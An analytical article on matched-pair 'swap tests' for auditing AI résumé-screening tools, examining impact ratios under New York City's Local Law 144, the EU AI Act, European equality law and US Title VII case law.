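DCWP has also set no requirements for the test data, so the auditor decides how many candidates to use, how realistic they are and which job to test. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. About 16 percent of the reports used test data and 75 percent used historical data; the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. One audit with test data scored the applicants with a random number generator. In another, every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit is likely to reveal anything about how the tool treats people.

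A careful swap test would be far better than that. It could also improve on historical data, which auditors may pool from several employers with different jobs and cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. A swap test can use the employer's actual criteria and cut-off, although the rule does not require it to.

### Impact ratios for matched candidates

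Suppose an employer adopts a new tool, and its auditor submits matched pairs of candidates that differ only in name. The tool advances 56 percent of the candidates with White names and 53 percent of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.53 / 0.56 = 0.95, well above four-fifths. Yet because of the name alone, the tool advances a net 3 fewer candidates with Black names in every 100.

The ratio is high because it depends on the gap relative to the selection rate:

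impact ratio = 1 − (callback gap / higher selection rate)

The impact ratio falls below 0.8 only if the gap between the two selection rates exceeds a fifth of the higher rate, or 11.2 points here. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a 3.2-point gap in callbacks from human employers. Among real applicants, differences in qualifications can also lower the ratio, but matching removes those differences, so the design of a swap test nearly guarantees a ratio close to 1.

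Gao and colleagues published tables that allow the same calculation for real models. The tables give one overall callback rate for each model, rounded to a whole percentage. The ratios below are calculated as if that rate were the midpoint between the two groups' rates.

| Model | Trait swapped | Callback rate | Callback gap | Pairs that flipped | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Race | 91% | 2.12 points | 5.8% | 0.98 |
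| Llama 3.1 8B | Race | 42% | 3.01 points | 15.2% | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Race | 13% | 0.16 points | 11.7% | 0.99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Sex | 25% | 5.80 points | 10.5% | 0.79 |

GPT-3.5's preference for White names was far too consistent to be chance, yet its ratio of 0.98 would look reassuring on an employer's website. Llama has the largest racial gap in the study, but its ratio is still 0.93. Of the study's 27 comparisons, 14 by race and 13 by sex, only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women gives a ratio below 0.8.

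Even that result depends heavily on Claude 3 Haiku's low callback rate, which was about a quarter of candidates. If the model had called back 60 percent with the same 5.8-point gap, the impact ratio would have been 0.91.

Another weakness of the ratio is that changes in opposite directions cancel out. Swapping the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in nearly 12 percent of pairs, but the changes went both ways in almost equal numbers, so the ratio barely reflected them. These changes could be noise or biases that differ from job to job.

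The auditor's choice of candidates also affects the ratio. If a tool advances 50 percent of a set of borderline candidates under White names and 40 percent under Black names, the ratio is 0.80. Adding an equal number of outstanding candidates, 99 percent of whom advance under any name, raises the overall rates to 74.5 and 69.5 percent and the ratio to 0.93, though the tool has not changed. An auditor might include strong candidates simply to make the sample realistic.

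The formula for tools that give scores is more sensitive, because about half of all candidates are above the median by definition. Suppose scores out of 100 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the tool takes three points off every candidate with a Black name. About 54 percent of the White versions and 46 percent of the Black versions would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But an employer who interviews only the top tenth would advance Black versions at about 0.7 times the rate of White ones. The published ratio would be above four-fifths even though the ratio in practice was below it, because the formula ignores the employer's cut-off. Audits of historical data have the same problem.

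Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, most of which used historical data, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable to one in 27, because each audit can contain many ratios, some for tiny groups, while each of Gao and colleagues' comparisons covers two large groups. The difference is still consistent with the arithmetic, since the ratio can fall for more reasons when the applicants are real.

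A swap test that fills in all the required tables is also hard to build. Morla and colleagues' thirty names covered six combinations of race and sex, and the city's rule has fourteen. Researchers can find names that suggest an Asian applicant, but no name reliably suggests the category "two or more races". An auditor could state the category on the application instead, as Wang and colleagues did with sex, although few real résumés include such a line. Or the auditor could leave a group out of the test data and then invoke the 2 percent exclusion. That exclusion was presumably meant for groups that rarely apply, but its wording does not distinguish them from groups the auditor left out.

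One legal objection to using a swap test is that the statute defines a bias audit as including a test of the tool's disparate impact, and a swap test cannot detect the harm done by a neutral criterion, such as a penalty for career gaps. Only real applications can reveal that harm, and a later section discusses a study of 4 million applications. DCWP allows test data and sets no conditions on their design, so it would probably accept a swap test from a first-time user of a tool. A rejected applicant's lawyer could still argue that the employer had never tested for disparate impact.

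An auditor is free to publish more than the ratio. The callback gap, the number of flips in each direction and the noise floor would take a few extra lines in the summary and let readers see what the 0.98 ratio for GPT-3.5 does not show.

### Applicants who do not state their race or sex

Audits of historical data require each applicant's race and sex, but many applicants don't report them. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 percent lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for most. The rule requires the auditor to report how many people are in the unknown category, but the ratios don't include them.

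Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone in the unknown category belonged to one group. The same method can be applied to the worked example in DCWP's notice, where the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and another 250 people were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640, or 27 percent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 420 / 640, or 66 percent. The White selection rate was 52 percent, so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The published table gives 0.84.

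The researchers acknowledge that this is the extreme case. Under this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones.

DCWP does not allow an audit to use inferred or imputed demographic data, so an employer cannot fill gaps in its data with software that guesses race or sex from a name. An employer with too few usable records may use other employers' historical data or test data.

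The swap test avoids the difficulty because the tester assigns each candidate's race and sex, so nobody has to ask real applicants. The ban on inference does not seem to extend to invented candidates, who have no actual race to guess wrongly. But the test depends on the tool making the same kind of guess from names that DCWP forbids auditors to make. If the vendor removes names before the tool sees the résumés, the test will find nothing, though other details on the résumé may still put applicants at a disadvantage.

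DCWP's guidance also gives employers an odd incentive not to collect demographic data. It directs employers that don't collect these data to use test data where historical data are insufficient. An employer with three years of records that include race and sex must use them, but an employer with three years of records that lack this information can apparently keep using test data, and a swap test would give it a ratio near 1 every year. Employers may have good reasons for not asking about race and sex, and DCWP could argue that they should pool their records with those of other employers. But the guidance does not require them to start collecting the data.

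### Enforcement

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Because every day of unaudited use is a separate violation, a year of it could cost up to about $546,000 if the city identified the employer.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study by Wright and colleagues, found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, although automated hiring tools are in wide use. Employers have so much freedom to decide that their tools fall outside the law that the researchers could not infer a violation from a missing audit, a situation they called "null compliance". Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, 96 percent were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and in 2025 they knew of no enforcement action by DCWP.

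In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 and called DCWP's enforcement ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential ones. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants to those employers have little reason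 to complain because they do not know that a tool assessed them.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could be especially useful for swap tests, because an inspector could check whether the tested version has the same instructions and cut-off as the one in use. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and conducted a fifth of those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it stands to gain if employers take the advice.

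The pressure has grown since. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But the pending rules it describes concern fees and customer-service chatbots, and DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directs employers to the rule and guidance from 2023. The city has also adopted *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study and a public report on how these tools affect employees but does not change the audit requirements.

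## Can a swap test satisfy the EU AI Act and European equality law?

The EU AI Act lets vendors choose their own measure of bias, whereas New York City specifies the ratio an auditor must publish. A vendor can use a swap test as part of its evidence under the Act, but no provision makes one sufficient. European equality law doesn't require an audit, but in a dispute a swap test can help a rejected applicant shift the burden of proof to the employer.

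### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists eight areas of use, which cover the usual subjects of swap tests (hiring, lending and triage). The employment area covers systems that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, influence promotion or dismissal, or monitor workers. Another area includes credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients. The other six are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, policing, migration, and the courts and elections.

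Coverage under the EU AI Act depends on what the vendor intends the system for. An employer who gives a tool's score the same weight as a cover letter can fall outside New York's law, but the tool is still high-risk under the Act. A vendor can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating people from their personal data, which a tool that scores résumés does.

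The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. But products built on language models rarely stay unchanged for long, and vendors and authorities may well disagree about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant design change.

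### What the vendor has to test

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text of Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set the technical requirements. Three of these articles matter most for bias.

Article 9 requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before selling it. Freedom from discrimination is one of those rights. The vendor must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and a swap test fits this well. For example, a vendor could commit in advance to using the equivalence test described earlier to show that the callback gap between two groups of names is smaller than 1 percentage point. If 5.8 percent of pairs flip and the true gap is zero, the vendor would need about 5,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing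 this.

Committing in advance also prevents a vendor from choosing the most flattering correction for multiple comparisons afterwards.

The vendor still chooses the margin, because Article 9 requires only that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable and sets no limit on its size. A tool with a true gap of 0.9 points could pass the test above. If it screened 100,000 people from the disadvantaged group, about 900 fewer of them would advance than if their names had been different. A pass also covers only the jobs, instructions and cut-offs that the vendor tested, and its customers may use others. The test does not measure the risk from neutral criteria.

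Article 10 requires a vendor that trains a model to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A swap test examines what the system does, so it cannot replace this work. It can help with detection, since a consistent penalty for certain names suggests that the vendor should look for a cause in the data.

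Many hiring vendors build on a language model that another firm trained, and they cannot inspect its training data. Article 10 applies only to the testing data when a system is developed without training a model. The Act does not make clear whether this limit covers a vendor that does no training itself but uses a model trained by another firm. Either way, a swap test is one of the few checks such a vendor can run without the model developer's help.

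The profiles used in a swap test may be testing data, which the Act defines as data for an independent evaluation before a system goes on sale. New York's term "test data" has a different meaning. Article 10 requires testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". This conflicts with good test design, which favours borderline candidates over a realistic mix. However, the article allows a combination of data sets to meet the standard, so a vendor can use borderline matched pairs alongside a larger, more typical sample of applications.

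Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies. A swap test does not measure accuracy. A tool that chose interviewees by lottery would have no callback gap, but it would be useless for finding good candidates. The test also cannot show whether a tool predicts job performance equally well for women and men, because that requires data on people who were hired. However, the repeated runs that measure the noise floor are useful evidence of consistency.

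### Does the Act prescribe a fairness metric?

The Act's text supports the common summary that it prescribes no fairness metric. It contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and Article 10 does not define how large a bias has to be or how to calculate it. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to report performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". Article 15 requires vendors to declare their accuracy metrics and tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, without naming any.

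The Act requires vendors to choose a metric. The tests under Article 9 must establish that the system complies with the other requirements, and the vendor must define the metrics for them beforehand. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate, and signed and dated test reports.

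A vendor whose tool behaved like GPT-3.5 could report the reassuring impact ratio to an authority and omit that decisions flipped more often in one direction. The Act would allow this if the vendor could defend its choice of metric.

### Sensitive data and the new Article 4a

To check whether a tool disadvantages real applicants of a certain ethnicity, someone has to know the applicants' ethnicity. European data protection law forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data without a specific legal ground. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

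The July 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which provides such a ground for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a paragraph of Article 10 that covered only vendors of high-risk systems. Employers and other deployers of those systems may now use it too, and so may vendors and deployers of other AI systems and models. The article does not require these newly covered groups to look for bias.

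The processing must be necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation has to pseudonymise the data where possible, restrict and record access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and document why it needed them. It must not let other parties access the data.

A swap test on invented profiles mostly avoids the restrictions on processing sensitive data, because a fictitious applicant such as Lakisha Washington is not a real person. This changes if the tester starts from real résumés, as Wang and colleagues did. Deleting the name may not make a résumé anonymous, because the employers and dates can still identify its owner, and a line about a trade union post or an illness would be special category data.

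The condition about synthetic data also gives vendors a reason to run a swap test first, because a vendor that wants to use real applicants' ethnicity has to explain why invented candidates are not enough. A good answer is that no number of invented matched pairs can show how a neutral criterion affects the people who actually apply. On a strict reading, the ban on access by other parties would also keep the real data from an independent auditor, whereas a vendor can give invented profiles to anyone.

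### The vendor marks its own work

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, credit scoring and most other systems in Annex III, Article 43 lets vendors do this themselves. The vendor checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration, and puts the CE mark on the product. The Act doesn't require an independent bias audit or a published table of results, both of which New York requires for hiring tools.

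A swap test can form part of the file, but at this stage no outsider assesses its quality. A vendor could test 100 pairs, find no significant gap, and describe the result as evidence of fairness. An authority would notice the flaw only if it asked for the file and had someone who understood how little 100 pairs can detect.

The vendor must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor that replaces the underlying language model can run the same matched pairs on the old and new versions. A larger callback gap in the new version is evidence that the change affects compliance, but accuracy or some other kind of bias may have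 changed even if the gap has not grown.

### The unfinished standard on bias

Vendors are waiting for technical standards to turn these general duties into specific tests. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, vendors who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard that accepted swap tests and set a minimum number of pairs would therefore have more practical effect on testing than the Act's own articles.

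The relevant draft standard is prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafters had reviewed the text at a three-day workshop in Delft and hoped to send it to the Commission by mid-June. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the catalogue of the German standards institute DIN, lists an English draft dated November 2026. The standard could be final before the duties begin in December 2027, but the schedule is tight.

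The scope statement in the catalogue covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices. It doesn't mention paired or counterfactual testing, but scope statements seldom describe methods, so the omission is weak evidence about the requirements.

The scope's reference to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" is more troubling. Equality law concerns how an applicant was treated, and an employer cannot make discrimination lawful by including it in a specification. The drafters may only want to exclude deliberate and lawful distinctions, such as a preference for trainees in a tool that recruits apprentices.

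The process leaves limited room to revise a draft. In October 2025 the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), decided that a draft may skip the final formal vote if its public enquiry, a consultation followed by a vote of national members, succeeds. Any comments would then be dealt with in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that supporters see a balance between speed and openness, while critics think the shortcut weakens consensus. A draft can still fail at the enquiry. According to ETUC, the draft on quality management won too few votes in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. However, the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité now lists it as a finished standard, EN 18286:2026, and the bias document as still under development.

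### Employers and monitoring after the sale

Employers have lighter duties than vendors. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Article 26 says deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system, make sure that the input data are relevant, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. None of this expressly requires a bias test, but a swap test is a sensible way for an employer to monitor a tool, because the employer can use its own job criteria and cut-off.

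If a bad result gives an employer reason to think that a system endangers fundamental rights, the employer must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. This gives a cautious employer an incentive to avoid testing, since without a test it may never have such a reason.

Article 27 goes further and requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit scoring or of life and health insurance pricing, but not to ordinary private employers. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how they will respond. A bank could include a swap test of its credit model as evidence on one possible harm, discrimination by name. The test would not cover privacy, the fairness of the bank's income criteria,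 or what a customer can do about a wrong decision.

An employer can also legally become a vendor. Article 25 transfers the vendor's duties to anyone who changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, as a firm might by building its own résumé screener on a general-purpose chatbot. The 2026 amendments require the original supplier to help such a firm with documentation, known failure modes and targeted access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and chatbot developers have a strong incentive to include that statement in their terms.

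Article 72 of the AI Act requires vendors to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after the sale, throughout each system's life. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Running the same matched pairs every month would show whether the tool's response to names had changed. Vendors would still need customers' records to see whether selection rates differ among real applicants.

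A swap test could also trigger a duty to report after the sale. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If a vendor's test on invented candidates shows a consistent penalty for foreign-sounding names in a product that employers already use, real applicants with such names have probably been harmed. The vendor would have to investigate and, if it established a link between the product and such a breach, notify the authorities. The fine for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

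### What authorities can test for themselves

Because vendors assess themselves, enforcement depends heavily on what authorities can do when they doubt an assessment. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already inspects products such as electrical goods. Article 74 gives them full access to a vendor's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. General product law also allows them to acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. For software, this would let an inspector pose as an employer, subscribe to a hiring tool and run thousands of matched pairs through it.

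An authority may demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if testing and auditing based on the vendor's data and documents have proved insufficient. A swap test that raised questions the documents could not answer would help the authority make that case.

Before the 2026 amendments, Article 77 allowed equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to request documents directly from vendors and employers. They now request access from the market surveillance authority, which must provide it without undue delay and obtain the documents from the company if necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The amendments did not change Article 77's provision on testing. If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody has breached a fundamental right, an equality body can submit a reasoned request, and the market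 surveillance authority must organise technical testing of the system, with the equality body closely involved.

This may be the Act's best opportunity for swap tests. A public body would design the test and could insist on using the employer's actual instructions and cut-off. But this depends on equality bodies having enough money and expertise to ask the right questions, and the Act sets no deadline beyond "a reasonable time".

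The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a résumé screener based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If an independent firm built the screener on the same model, a national authority would supervise that firm. The employer using the screener would answer to national authorities in both cases. The AI Office can order access to a system, make a company preserve data and documents, and appoint outside experts as auditors. An order to preserve a particular version could be valuable because a swap test cannot be repeated on a model that no longer exists.

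### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and the burden of proof

The postponement to 2027 does not affect equality law, which already applies to employers who use AI. In employment, EU Directive 2000/43 covers race and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54 covers sex. Member states have to turn all three into national law.

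Direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats one person less favourably than it treats, has treated or "would" treat another in a comparable situation, because of a protected trait. The word "would" allows a court to compare the claimant with a hypothetical person, which suits a swap test because the second résumé in a matched pair describes such a person. An employer can justify direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job, and the law permits no margin. A vendor's 0.9-point gap may be an acceptable residual risk under the AI Act, but an applicant who lost an interview because of her name still has a claim.

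Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A swap test is nearly irrelevant here, since the criterion treats both members of a pair alike. Courts rely on statistics instead, without a fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule. In the Seymour-Smith case of 1999, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected only employees with two years' service, a condition that 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met, a ratio of 0.89. The court said these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met the condition, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

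The directives split the burden of proof in civil cases. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that no discrimination occurred. Suppose a tool rejects an applicant with a Turkish name, and an equality body tests the same tool on 5,000 matched pairs. In 150 pairs only the application with the German name succeeds, and in 50 only the one with the Turkish name does. This callback gap of 2 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and a court could reasonably presume discrimination from it. The employer might argue that the names suggest social class as well as ethnicity, a limitation that a later section examines.

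The average gap does not show what happened to this applicant. The employer can respond by running her application through the tool many times under Turkish and German names. If its score falls well below the cut-off every time under both, the employer has a strong answer to the claim of direct discrimination. If the German version often passes, the test has weakened the employer's defence. In either case the employer must show that the tool has not changed since the rejection.

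The applicant's main difficulty is getting access to the employer's tool. She can probably test the public model, but the employer will reply that its tool uses different instructions. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information could help to establish a presumption of discrimination. A claimant could argue by analogy that refusing to let anyone test the hiring tool should also count against the employer, but the court has not settled that question. From December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. An explanation could disclose which tool the employer used and for what, but it would not replace testing the tool.

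The use of invented candidates does not rule out a finding of discrimination. In the Feryn case of 2008, a Belgian firm that installed garage doors had publicly said that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice found direct discrimination even though no individual had complained. National law decides whether an equality body may sue in such a case. However, the court held in the Kratzer case of 2016 that the directives do not protect somebody who applies for a job only to claim compensation, so a tester cannot expect compensation for discovering bias against an invented candidate.

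### Situation testing as evidence

European lawyers call paired tests of employers, landlords or nightclubs "situation testing". Member states differ on whether and how courts may use the results, and few have detailed rules.

In 2002 France's highest criminal court accepted evidence from an anti-racism organisation's tests at nightclubs. In 2006 the legislature added Article 225-3-1 to the criminal code, which makes proven discrimination an offence even if the victims asked for the service, job or contract only to demonstrate it. The article refers to "persons" who made a request, which fits two people at a nightclub door better than 5,000 invented résumés. Criminal discrimination also requires intent, and the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A prosecutor would therefore need more than a changed output in a swap test, for example evidence that the employer knew the tool was biased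 and kept using it. A swap test is more promising in the civil courts, because French labour law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has presented facts that suggest discrimination.

Belgium gives its inspectors a more direct role. Its 2007 anti-discrimination laws list facts that can raise a presumption of discrimination, including a pattern of unfavourable treatment and evidence that the claimant's situation is comparable with that of a reference person. A 2017 ordinance of the Brussels region lets labour inspectors send employers pairs of similar applications that differ in a protected trait. The inspectors must have serious indications of discrimination beforehand, and they must not provoke it. If the employer screens with AI, the pairs pass through the real tool, its cut-off and the recruiter's review, whereas a laboratory test covers at most the tool and the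 cut-off. But an inspector cannot send thousands of applications for one vacancy without attracting attention, so the test can detect only a large bias unless it covers many vacancies.

The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act, but British vendors must comply when employers in the EU use their output. The Equality Act 2010 defines direct and indirect discrimination much as the directives do. It also shifts the burden of proof once there are facts from which a tribunal could find discrimination if there were no other explanation. British tribunals have likewise refused to compensate applicants who did not really want the job, as in Keane v Investigo (2009). Public bodies must also consider equality in their work. In Bridges v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether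 the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the confidentiality of the supplier's training data as an excuse. A British public employer that cannot see its supplier's training data could still run a swap test on its hiring tool, and after this ruling it would find it hard to justify doing no testing.

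## What does a swap test prove under American discrimination law?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant who sues under it can use a swap test as strong evidence of disparate treatment, though she will usually need other evidence too. The test provides little evidence about disparate impact. The distinction matters more now because federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims but still pursue disparate treatment.

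### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII forbids an employer to reject someone "because of" a protected trait. The Supreme Court explained how to apply those words in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which involved three employers that had allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, told courts to "change one thing at a time" and check whether the outcome changes. If it does, that thing is a but-for cause. An outcome can have several such causes, as when a car accident happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal.

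A swap test applies the but-for test of causation almost literally, by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the outcome changes. It also answers the employer's most natural defense, that the résumé was weak. If the same weak résumé gets an interview under another name, the name and the weakness are both but-for causes of the rejection, and Title VII requires only that the protected trait be one of them.

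The majority in Bostock stressed that the law protects individuals. An employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine has discriminated twice, even if men and women fare equally overall. On that reasoning, flips in opposite directions do not cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-oss-120b's flips split almost evenly between the two directions. Each flip would represent a person rejected because of race if it were a stable reaction to the name, but not if it were noise. A lawyer therefore needs repeated runs to tell the two apart, whereas a regulator concerned with group outcomes might need only the gap between groups.

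The justices in Bostock disagreed about what to hold fixed when changing the employee's sex. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. The main dissent compared him with a woman attracted to women, and so found no sex discrimination. Some legal philosophers conclude that the but-for test cannot define discrimination, because choosing the comparison already requires a view about how the employer ought to behave. Swapping only the name on a résumé mostly avoids this objection, since almost nobody thinks an employer may prefer Emily to Lakisha. But if the résumé lists a women's college, a tester who changes a woman's name to a man's must decide whether to change the college too, and Bostock gives no clear answer.

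In a report for Congress, *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes*, Back and Cole (2021) examined whether the reasoning in *Bostock* extends to other civil rights laws. The answer matters for swap tests in lending and medical triage, where Title VII does not apply.

### Whose intent?

Disparate treatment requires intentional discrimination. In a 1979 case about a state's hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly because of an effect on a group, and that foreseeing the effect is not enough. An employer who buys a screening tool and the vendor who sells it may not know that it marks down certain names, and the law does not treat a language model as a person with its own intentions.

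The applicant's best argument for intentional discrimination rests on *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). A battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and the Supreme Court held that an explicit sex-based rule is intentional discrimination even if the motive is benevolent. A tool that lowers applicants' scores for having Black names works much like an explicit racial rule. The employer can reply that Johnson Controls' managers wrote their rule and knew what was in it. Courts have not settled how the ruling applies to software that nobody instructed to consider race. An employer who has never tested its tool probably has a real defence. That defence is much weaker if the employer has seen a consistent penalty in a swap test and keeps using the tool. This gives a cautious employer some reason not to test, as the EU AI Act also does.

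Applicants rarely have direct evidence of intent, but *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) lets them prove it indirectly. The applicant shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her in circumstances suggesting discrimination. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason, and she tries to show that it is a pretext. If the employer says that the tool rejected her for lack of supervisory experience, but the tool advances the same résumé under a White name, that result is evidence of pretext.

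In 1991, Congress made the causal test easier for Title VII plaintiffs, who now need to show only that a protected trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but it does not have to pay damages or hire the applicant. A swap test could therefore matter if an applicant's score fell under one name, even if she would have missed the cut-off under both. Age claims and claims under Section 1981, an older law against racial discrimination in contracts, have no such provision and require a but-for cause.

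### From average applicants to this one

A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 rejected about 10 percent of candidates with Black names, roughly 2,400 of 24,024. In 953 of those cases, it accepted the same candidate under the White name. If a person with a Black name knew only that this model had rejected her, the chance that the name made the difference would be about 40 percent, which falls short of that standard. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance would be only about 15 percent despite a larger callback gap, because that model rejected so many more people under either name.

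Neither figure is enough to win. (By the same arithmetic, a White candidate rejected by GPT-3.5 would have had a 23 percent chance of being accepted under a Black name.) The applicant needs a swap test on her own application, repeated enough times to distinguish the name's effect from random variation. Even then, if the tool accepts her 60 percent of the time under a White name and 50 percent under her own, nobody can know whether her one real run would have gone differently under the White name. The name explains about 10 of every 50 rejections. The motivating-factor rule fits this situation better than the but-for test does, but no settled case law covers a decision-maker whose decisions are partly random.

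A claimant also has to test the system the employer actually used. Federal courts admit expert evidence only if the method is reliable and fits the facts in dispute, and an expert who tested the public version of a model has not tested the employer's instructions, job criteria and cut-off. The employer and the vendor hold these, and a claimant normally gets them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties must hand over relevant evidence. By then the vendor may have replaced the model.

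Swap tests are better suited to group claims than to individual ones. In a "pattern or practice" case, the government tries to show that discrimination was the employer's standard procedure. Courts accept statistics in these cases, usually alongside the experiences of actual applicants. If a swap test run on the employer's own configuration found a consistent callback gap across thousands of matched pairs, it would be unusually clean statistical evidence, because differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

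### A gap that favours women or minorities

Some language models favour women or candidates with Black names (a later section covers the evidence), and Title VII treats those gaps the same way as gaps that favour men or White candidates. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion at an Ohio state agency to a lesbian colleague and later lost her existing job to a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower court also required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency discriminated against the majority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, so a rejected White man can use a swap test on the same terms as a rejected Black woman.

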